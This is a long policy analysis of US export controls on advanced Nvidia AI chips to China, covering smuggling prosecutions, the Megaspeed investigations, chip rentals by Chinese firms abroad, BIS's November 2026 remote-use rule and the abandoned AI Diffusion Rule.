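The smuggling methods in the public cases are fairly ordinary. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending controlled Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to build location checks into chips, and says the alleged exports ran from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025. Prosecutors put the value of the shipments in the tens of millions of dollars.

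Other defendants allegedly used front companies. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. They said the group bought the chips through a company that presented itself as an estate agency but had never handled a property sale. The shipments allegedly included 400 A100 chips.

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a Texas case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The pleas establish that at least one scheme involved chips worth a substantial sum, whereas an indictment would only allege it. According to prosecutors, people in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and misdescribed the goods in shipping papers.

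The case against Earthmade Computer, a California server business, is newer and larger. Rajaraman and colleagues report that its owner was arrested on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. The servers contained A100s and H100s, as well as RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells mainly to gamers but which are powerful enough to fall under the controls. The $300 million therefore can't all be counted as data-centre chips.

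The largest public case involves the American server builder Supermicro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the company, including an executive and another senior employee, but did not charge Supermicro itself. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Avellar and Grunewald write that, to get through inspections, the defendants allegedly replaced servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. If the allegations are true, even an inspector's visit did not reveal that the servers were gone.

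Nearly all these cases have a strong American connection, such as a California exporter, a Texas company or an American manufacturer's staff. They reach American courts because the defendants, witnesses or bank accounts are accessible to US authorities. An unlicensed shipment to China by a reseller with no American ties is much less likely to lead to a US indictment, so the court record shows how some smuggling works but is a poor guide to which routes carry the most chips. The record also lags behind the smuggling. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators pieced the California cases together from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had gone.

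Occasionally the evidence starts with the buyer in China. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, reportedly found 32 Nvidia B300s in the networks of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Lava identified the chips correctly, somebody probably broke the rules to get them there. The chips would fill only about four standard servers, but the finding is troubling because a state telecoms company is among the customers that the controls were most clearly meant to stop. The finding does not show what route the chips took, and it comes from a private firm's analysis rather than a court.

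### Megaspeed: the investigations

The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore with subsidiaries elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed has supplied computing power to Chinese customers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, it acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 onwards, including more than 136,000 GPUs. If even a quarter of those GPUs had gone to China, the diversion would be far larger than any a US court has established. But Megaspeed could legally buy chips for use in Malaysia. The company denies wrongdoing, and no charges have been brought yet.

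US officials have confirmed the outline of their inquiry into Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department opened in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because it resisted Nvidia's attempts to inspect the systems, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Both accounts could be true, but Nvidia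 gets more credit in Jensen Huang's, where it acted on its own suspicions, than in the officials', where it acted a month after the government asked for its sales records.

Singapore's police and customs separately began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Evertiq reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore.

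The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and how it came to do so is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a log that separates confirmed events from allegations, summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. Unnamed officials told the paper that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce investigators in August 2025 to say that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". The paper also reported that Commerce paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request. Singapore says it asked the US authorities for help in September 2025 and received little. None of this shows that anyone improperly protected Megaspeed, but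 two governments have investigated the same servers for well over a year without publicly establishing where they all went.

### Shipments after the cut-off

Megaspeed apparently kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports. An internal list of Megaspeed's contracts, obtained by Reuters and described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), suggests one way this could have happened. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded an $804 million order with Aivres, a California server builder, for 249 GB300 systems, a Blackwell product. The two sums are close, but Reuters could not confirm which of the recorded orders were delivered.

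The order shows the problem with a manufacturer's blacklist. Nvidia can refuse to sell to Megaspeed, but an independent server builder that already has Nvidia's chips can still fill Megaspeed's order unless Nvidia or the government stops the builder too. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. The affiliates rule, which might have extended that listing to Aivres, is still suspended. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was finishing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

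The list has 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, with a total value of about $13.3 billion, but that figure includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals as well as purchases. The main orders for servers with H100s and H200s total about 6,500 machines, or around 52,000 chips if each has the usual eight.

Much of the demand came from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In March 2025 it agreed to deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for computing systems under a contract lasting until 2028. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of Megaspeed's orders from Aivres. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers for Alibaba to use remotely. If so, the chips could have stayed in Southeast Asia while serving a Chinese company, which would be rental rather than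 smuggling.

According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the records do not show whether any hardware reached China, who the final users were, or whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely.

Other reporting comes closer to showing physical diversion. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says *The New York Times* traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang. In late November 2026, journalists also reported a complete GB300 rack at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said it had sent it to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has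 confirmed how it got from Malaysia to Shanghai. This is the most concrete public sign that advanced hardware connected to Megaspeed reached China, but it is only one rack, and the site's link to Megaspeed does not show that Megaspeed moved it.

### The November 2026 crisis

Controlled chips may reach China through companies based in other countries. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

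President Trump had publicly called for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO and took credit for it. He also said that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Several congressional investigations into the affair and the suspected diversion of chips continue (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

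Jensen Huang admitted the affair, but the claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence has not been established. It comes from unnamed US officials, China has called it groundless, and Reuters could not verify it. Singapore investigated her, but not for espionage. There is no public evidence that the relationship got Megaspeed any chips it would not otherwise have received. A lawyer for Nvidia told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she had claimed, and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

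Hours after the board's vote, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule at length, reports that the rule requires a licence for every item subject to US export law, with a presumption of denial. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The rule does not say that any diversion took place, and BIS did not have to show that it had, because it can list a company on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction.

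Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the company never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, has cooperated with the US authorities and has hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs. If Megaspeed can show an independent inspector all 136,000 chips, working and with matching serial numbers, that would remove most of the case that it smuggled chips on a large scale.

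### How many chips get through?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and public estimates differ widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The range is so wide because researchers have to work from incomplete evidence, such as press investigations of individual deals, and then judge how much they have missed. Suppose the known cases for a year come to 20,000 chips. The true total is 40,000 if journalists and investigators find half of all smuggled chips, but 200,000 if they find a tenth. There is little public evidence about which is closer, so the estimate depends mostly on a guess about the detection rate. The count of known cases may also be wrong, because a seller who claims to have thousands of H100s may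 have none, and two journalists may unknowingly describe the same shipment.

The number of smuggled chips can also be estimated from spending. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a report that about $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Megaspeed's recorded orders, $578 million for 2,362 H100 servers, suggest a regional price of roughly $31,000 per chip if each server has eight. At that price, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year at the same rate, which is close to the CNAS median. But smugglers charge a premium, and if Chinese buyers paid twice as much, the annual figure falls to about 65,000. The quarter also may not have been typical, because it came just after the United States stopped sales of the H20, when Chinese companies had an unusually strong reason to look elsewhere.

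The Supermicro indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of that same spring. As a rough check, if one alleged scheme could move that much, an estimate of $1 billion for a whole quarter does not seem too high. A single case of that size could also change a year's total by tens of thousands of chips, and researchers in early 2025 could not have known about this one.

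Analysts can in principle use trade statistics to detect re-export, by comparing the number of chips a country imports with the number its data centres use, but the number in use is uncertain. Megaspeed's records include an agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, enough for tens of thousands of chips. An analyst who overlooked that site, or counted it before it opened, could miscount by more chips than CNAS's low estimate for all smuggling to China.

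### A small share of Nvidia's sales

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. He argued that the newest systems are too heavy to smuggle easily, and that customers know the rules and monitor their own equipment. Nvidia has said that building a data centre from smuggled parts makes little technical or commercial sense, because the company services only authorised products.

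The guilty pleas in Texas and the restricted hardware reportedly found in China contradict the first claim. The argument about weight also looks weak. The rack reported in Shanghai is the kind he described and weighs well over a tonne, but air freight routinely carries such loads, so the smuggler's main problem is the paperwork. The point about service is stronger, since a large cluster breaks down constantly and needs replacement parts. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that small companies in Shenzhen were already repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month.

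Nvidia's position is easier to defend if the claim is that diversion is a small part of its business. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, its data-centre revenue was about $41 billion, so $1 billion of smuggled chips would be around 2.4 per cent. At $31,000 each, the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would cost about $4.3 billion, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025. By Jensen Huang's figures, the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper chips in 2024, about nine times the CNAS median.

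The same 140,000 chips look much more significant when compared with what China could buy legally. Nvidia's legal revenue from China that year was about $17 billion, and the smuggled chips would have been worth roughly a quarter of that. They would count for more in computing power, because the best chip Nvidia could freely sell to China in 2024 was the H20. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of more than 900,000 H20s.

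In theory, 140,000 H100s working together could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, who may each hold a few dozen or a few thousand. So an estimate of the total is little help in judging whether any single Chinese developer has enough to train a leading model. That depends on the size of the largest clusters, for which there is even less public evidence than for the total.

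## Can Chinese firms use the chips without importing them?

A Chinese developer that needs a large cluster can use chips that stay abroad instead of smuggling them in. It could set up a foreign subsidiary that buys the chips and runs them in its own data centre. It could rent them from a data-centre company in a country such as Malaysia, as Megaspeed's Chinese customers did. Or it could open an account with an American cloud company and use chips in the United States. US law has treated these arrangements very differently, although engineers in China would work in much the same way under all three, sending data and programs over a network and getting results back.

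| Arrangement | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary buys chips | No licence in most countries | Needs a licence, though some companies doubted this between May 2025 and May 2026 | Needs a licence |
| A data centre abroad rents chips to a Chinese firm | No licence | No licence | Needs a licence above a threshold, except for recommender systems |
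| A Chinese firm rents chips in the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The table does not cover companies on the Entity List or any use connected with weapons or military intelligence. Both face further restrictions. An American company's data centre in Malaysia belongs in the middle row, because its chips have left the United States.

### Export law and rented computers

Export law regulates the movement of things, so BIS can require a licence to ship a server to a recipient in Malaysia. If a Malaysian company then rents that server to a Chinese firm, the chips stay in Malaysia under the same owner, and only the firm's data and results cross a border.

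BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer in a country where shipping the same chips would need a licence. BIS also took the view that a company was not exporting a program by letting foreigners use it on the company's American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

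This approach suits AI badly because a developer that rents chips to train a model can download the finished model, which is the main thing it wanted the chips for. By contrast, someone who uses accounting software on a distant server gets a set of accounts but not the software. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Morrison Foerster lists that control among the parts of the rule that BIS removed in November 2026.

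Rentals were always subject to some restrictions. BIS had long restricted support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and in May 2025 it warned that these restrictions could apply to chips for cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers. But they applied only if the supplier knew about the weapons or intelligence use, which an ordinary commercial rental would not reveal.

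### The doubtful year for subsidiaries

The headquarters rule has covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 17 November 2023. The confusion started later, when BIS moved the rule to a different part of its regulations.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from its original section into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but it did not restore the older text to its original section. A distributor could reasonably ask whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed along with the worldwide one.

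On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a post for the law firm Holland & Knight, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out that the decision probably made little practical difference, since the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

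On 29 May an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The memo alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to get the most advanced chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published its guidance, which confirmed that the headquarters rule had stayed in force throughout.

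That did not end the argument inside the government. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that officials spent the following week disputing whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. (Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only a little over 12 passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.)

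BIS has the better legal argument, because the requirement was in the published regulations the whole time and a press release does not repeal a regulation. However, the worldwide requirement was also in those regulations, and BIS had publicly said it would not enforce it. Exporters had to work out which parts of the same provision still applied, and BIS took a year to tell them. Quite possibly, there was a gap in practice but not in law.

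There is no public count of the chips that subsidiaries bought during that year. The guidance suggests that BIS expected some to be in use already, because it allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define the term.

### Moonshot in Thailand

The difference between buying and renting chips matters for the most prominent accusation against a Chinese AI developer. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Kratsios said this broke US export rules. The accusation came days after Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3.

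Kratsios described both acquiring servers and using them, which the export rules treat differently. If Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries acquired the servers, it needed a licence under the headquarters rule, wherever the machines were. If Moonshot only used servers that a Thai company had bought for itself, the rules in force that July generally allowed it. The seller might still have broken the law if it knew that the Thai company was buying on Moonshot's behalf. The case therefore depends on who owned the machines and what the sellers knew, and Kratsios did not establish either in his post.

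Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* that the US government was investigating.

Later reports suggest that Moonshot was looking for chips in several places. In November 2026 Bloomberg described documents showing that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, Moonshot was renting the servers, but somebody must first have brought the banned hardware into the country. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company also approached European operators, mainly for capacity to run models, though it asked about training clusters too.

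### Tencent's lease with Oracle

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, came close to a much larger rental. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that it had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Southeast Asian data centres from Oracle, an American cloud company. The lease was to last five years and cost an estimated $7 billion, with about 30 per cent due upfront. This is equivalent to $14,000 per chip per year, or about $1.60 an hour.

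On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the deal after US officials raised concerns (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions. The cancellation came about two weeks before BIS had a specific rule against such leases, so officials apparently stopped the deal by persuasion, which is much easier with an American lessor than with a small company in Johor.

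Tencent also faced pressure in China, where senior officials from its home province, Guangdong, reportedly visited the company and urged it to support Chinese-made chips. Washington and Beijing both had reasons to dislike the lease, so its collapse can't be credited to American pressure alone.

Nvidia had meanwhile told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their capacity, according to another *Financial Times* report that Stan cites. This limit would have been loose, since a partner with 100,000 chips could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies.

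### How the new control works

BIS closed much of this route on 19 November 2026 with a new section, 15 CFR 744.24. The section makes the licence requirement for supplying chips depend on who will use them, rather than treating chip rental as an export. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies covered by the headquarters rule, chiefly Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

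Suppose a Japanese data-centre company orders 2,000 B200s and plans to rent half of them to a developer in Shenzhen. The server builder needs a licence for the sale if it knows, or has good reason to know, of the plan. It can't ship without asking, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. It also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

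The Japanese company might instead buy the chips for local customers and sign up the Shenzhen developer a year later. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though nobody moves or sells the chips, so the company would need its own licence before serving the developer. Morrison Foerster says the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

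"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in combined total processing performance (TPP). The company cannot stay below that figure by splitting one cluster between Tokyo and Osaka, because BIS counts the chips in "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Data centres that were already renting this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions", so BIS is threatening its supply of new chips. That threat is serious if the operator needs to keep buying Nvidia's latest products, but weak if it already has all the chips it wants.

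BIS will review applications case by case. Oddly, this means a Chinese company that wants to own chips in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, while one that wants to rent the same chips from a Singaporean company does not. BIS may consider renting less dangerous, or it may want room to approve some existing contracts.

### What the threshold means in chips

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so about 330 B200s reach the threshold. For the B300 the number is roughly 215, or three of the large racks that hold 72 chips each. The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot documents would be just over the threshold if each has the usual eight chips. Tencent's lease would have been at least 130 times the threshold, assuming the chips were as powerful as H100s.

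BIS says the rule targets levels of compute that developers can use to train or run advanced models. A cluster of 760 H100s is small by that standard. At 40 per cent of its theoretical peak speed, it would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

A cluster of 760 H100s is still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for the final training run. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. V3 is now two years old and well behind the best models, and the figure excludes earlier experiments. But better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, so a fixed compute threshold will allow more capable models over time.

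### What the rule leaves open

The rule on linked data centres is better suited to training than to running finished models. Chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, so their sites would almost certainly count as linked. A company running a finished model can put a separate copy in each data centre, and the copies need little contact. If a Chinese chatbot company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips to serve its users and might never cross the threshold. Whether BIS would treat those sites as linked depends on how it interprets sharing resources and balancing workloads.

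The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to police, because a customer can use the same chips to train a language model. The data centre's operator would see heavy chip use in both cases, and many operators avoid looking at their customers' programs and data.

Customers can also hide who they are. The control covers "indirect" access, so putting a middleman between the data centre and the Chinese company does not make the arrangement legal, but it does make it harder to discover, as resellers do with smuggled chips. Opening an account under a false name is cheaper than setting up a fake data centre full of replica servers, though a customer who rents hundreds of chips for months leaves a long trail of payments and network traffic.

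The control's largest omission is data centres in the United States. BIS wrote it for chips that go to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The US government can at least question and pressure American cloud companies easily, as Oracle found with its overseas lease.

The Remote Access Security Act could deal with this more directly by extending export controls to remote access. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025. He argued that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Under the bill, BIS could require a licence for remote access without having to identify a shipment or a change of use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate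 has not. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists three export-control bills in the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them.

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on BIS's rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises them to consider raising concerns about the threshold and about how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with several connected data centres may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would make its network less efficient. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". Those statements worry operators because BIS had said since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, and many operators signed long contracts on that basis.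 If BIS now treats some of those contracts as illegal from the start, operators could be penalised for earlier rentals even if they get a licence to continue.

Some of these objections are about fairness to companies that followed the old rules, and BIS could address them with a clear amnesty. The burden of checking customers is harder to resolve. A server builder may know the data-centre company that places the order but not that company's customers, let alone who owns them. Without such checks, though, BIS could catch only the sellers who put the plan in writing.

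### Can the owner switch the chips off?

There is a case for letting Chinese companies rent chips that the United States will not sell them. Rented chips stay outside China, and their owner can cut off the customer if it breaks the contract or if relations between the two countries get worse. When Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease, it kept the chips for other customers. Once 100,000 chips are in Shenzhen, the United States has no practical way to get them back. Renting also brings revenue to American or allied companies, and the customer cannot take the hardware apart or pass it on to a military laboratory.

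This argument is fairly strong for running models. A Chinese company that depends on rented chips to answer its users' questions would have to find replacements as soon as the owner cut it off, and in a crisis there might be none. So the threat of a cut-off could be useful to Washington even if nobody carried it out.

Cutting off a customer's access is a much weaker control for training, because the customer can keep the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the customer could download in under half an hour at ten gigabits per second. If the company renting out the chips cuts the customer off the next day, the customer cannot use them for further training but can still run the model on other chips or publish it for anyone to use.

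The switch also helps only if whoever controls it is willing to use it. Oracle has a lot to lose by defying the US government. A Southeast Asian company that earns most of its income from one Chinese customer has much less reason to cut that customer off, and none if the customer secretly owns it. A cloud company also needs to know that something is wrong, and one that sees only an account name and a power bill may not know that a laboratory linked to the Chinese army is using its chips.

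A licence could deal with part of this problem. BIS can attach conditions when it approves a rental, so it could require the operator to verify its customers, keep records of large training runs and cut off access on request. It could also allow rentals for running models but not for training them. That would keep much of the benefit of foreign control, provided the operator can tell the two apart.

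## How does the United States license AI chips for the rest of the world?

The US government wants other countries to build their data centres with American chips, but a chip sold abroad can be resold or rented to a Chinese company. Until 2025 BIS dealt with this mainly by requiring a licence for chips going to countries it listed as risky. From October 2023 the list included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil. Since the start of 2025 the government has written and abandoned a worldwide quota system, made deals with individual Gulf states, and then added five countries to the list.

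### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites news reports that Biden officials indicated they had consulted Trump's team about the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in its 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that any export of advanced AI chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. But it also thought the world would lose much of the benefit of AI if trustworthy foreign organisations could not buy chips in quantity, and that American developers would need large clusters abroad. BIS wanted the largest training clusters to be in places where the risk was comparatively low.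 It therefore required a licence for every destination, but exempted some exports and made licences for others easy or nearly impossible to get, depending on the country, the amount of compute and the buyer's security.

The rule divided countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which were exempt from the licence requirement. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, where BIS would deny licences by default. Nearly every other country was in the middle tier, including Malaysia, Brazil, India, Israel, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

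Middle-tier countries could buy chips only up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service explains that BIS wanted to stop China from building up compute by proxy in these countries. A cap on a country's total purchases limits how many chips buyers secretly working for Chinese companies can pass on, even when BIS cannot tell which buyers they are.

The rule restricted the weights of only the most advanced closed models and exempted open-weight ones. This restriction would have stopped a Chinese company from getting around the chip limits by obtaining a finished model.

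### What it would have meant for Malaysia

Malaysia was in the middle tier, and its data centres could have obtained chips in four main ways. The table gives the limits in total processing performance (TPP) and in H100 equivalents.

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
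| A Malaysian company with BIS pre-approval | 633 million TPP by the end of 2025, rising to 5,064 million by the end of 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| An American cloud company with BIS pre-approval | 7 per cent of the company's worldwide AI compute | depends on the company |

The 790 million allowance covered three years. It would have been tight for a country with Malaysia's ambitions, since one large site of the kind Megaspeed contracted for could have used up most of it. If Malaysia's government had made security commitments to Washington, it could have had the allowance doubled to about 100,000 H100s.

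Chips bought by data-centre companies that BIS had pre-approved as "validated end users" did not count against the national limit. BIS planned to grant this status to companies that met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer screening. A Malaysian operator with this status could have built a cluster several times the size of Malaysia's ordinary allocation, but it would have had to let American officials scrutinise its business.

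An American cloud company such as Microsoft could have used a single approval for sites in many countries, provided it kept at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the top tier. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put the equivalent of 140,000 in Malaysia.

Small orders were the weakest part of the system because they needed no licence and did not count against the national allowance. A smuggler with ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 H100s a year this way, provided the sellers did not notice. The rule would have made it much harder for a company like Megaspeed to buy 136,000 GPUs without Washington's approval, but it would have done less to stop many small resellers.

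### Objections, and the decision not to enforce the rule

Many governments disliked being in the middle tier. The day BIS released the rule, the European Commission said it was concerned about restrictions on some member states and argued that letting the EU buy chips without limits was in America's own interest. The tiers split the EU's single market, so a company could have faced a cap in Poland but none in Germany. Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops, and BIS did not explain in detail why its data centres were a greater risk than Spain's.

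The industry's objections were mostly about sales and paperwork. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule before BIS had released it. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for the new administration to drop the quantitative limits on middle-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres. He warned that customers who could not rely on American supply would turn to China. Microsoft's opposition to the caps is more notable than Nvidia's because Microsoft was well placed to get pre-approval, although it also had data centres planned in many of the capped countries.

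Defenders of the rule could reply that the caps were generous. Fifty thousand H100s in one cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, and few middle-tier countries had anything close to that many in early 2025. Defenders could also point out that Nvidia was selling nearly every advanced chip it could get made. A chip that Malaysia could not buy would probably have gone to a customer in Texas or Japan, so the caps would have redirected more sales than they prevented. That argument was good while chips were scarce, but it would be poor in a year when Nvidia had chips left over.

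Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule and asked BIS to tighten it by lowering the threshold for small orders. It also wanted to allow countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic had its own interest in the rule because it competes with developers who would have had less compute under the caps.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the pre-approval system suggests that the Biden administration may have been ready to approve a great many exports, with safeguards against Chinese access. Both sides tended to overlook this point. The rule's strictness in practice would have depended on how quickly BIS handled the applications, but this was never tested.

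On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule stifled innovation and burdened companies, and promised a replacement. The Congressional Research Service saw this as a shift from licensing exports in advance to reacting to violations. BIS would have learned from licence applications who was buying large numbers of chips in Malaysia or Thailand. Without the applications, it had to rely on companies' records, tip-offs and the press.

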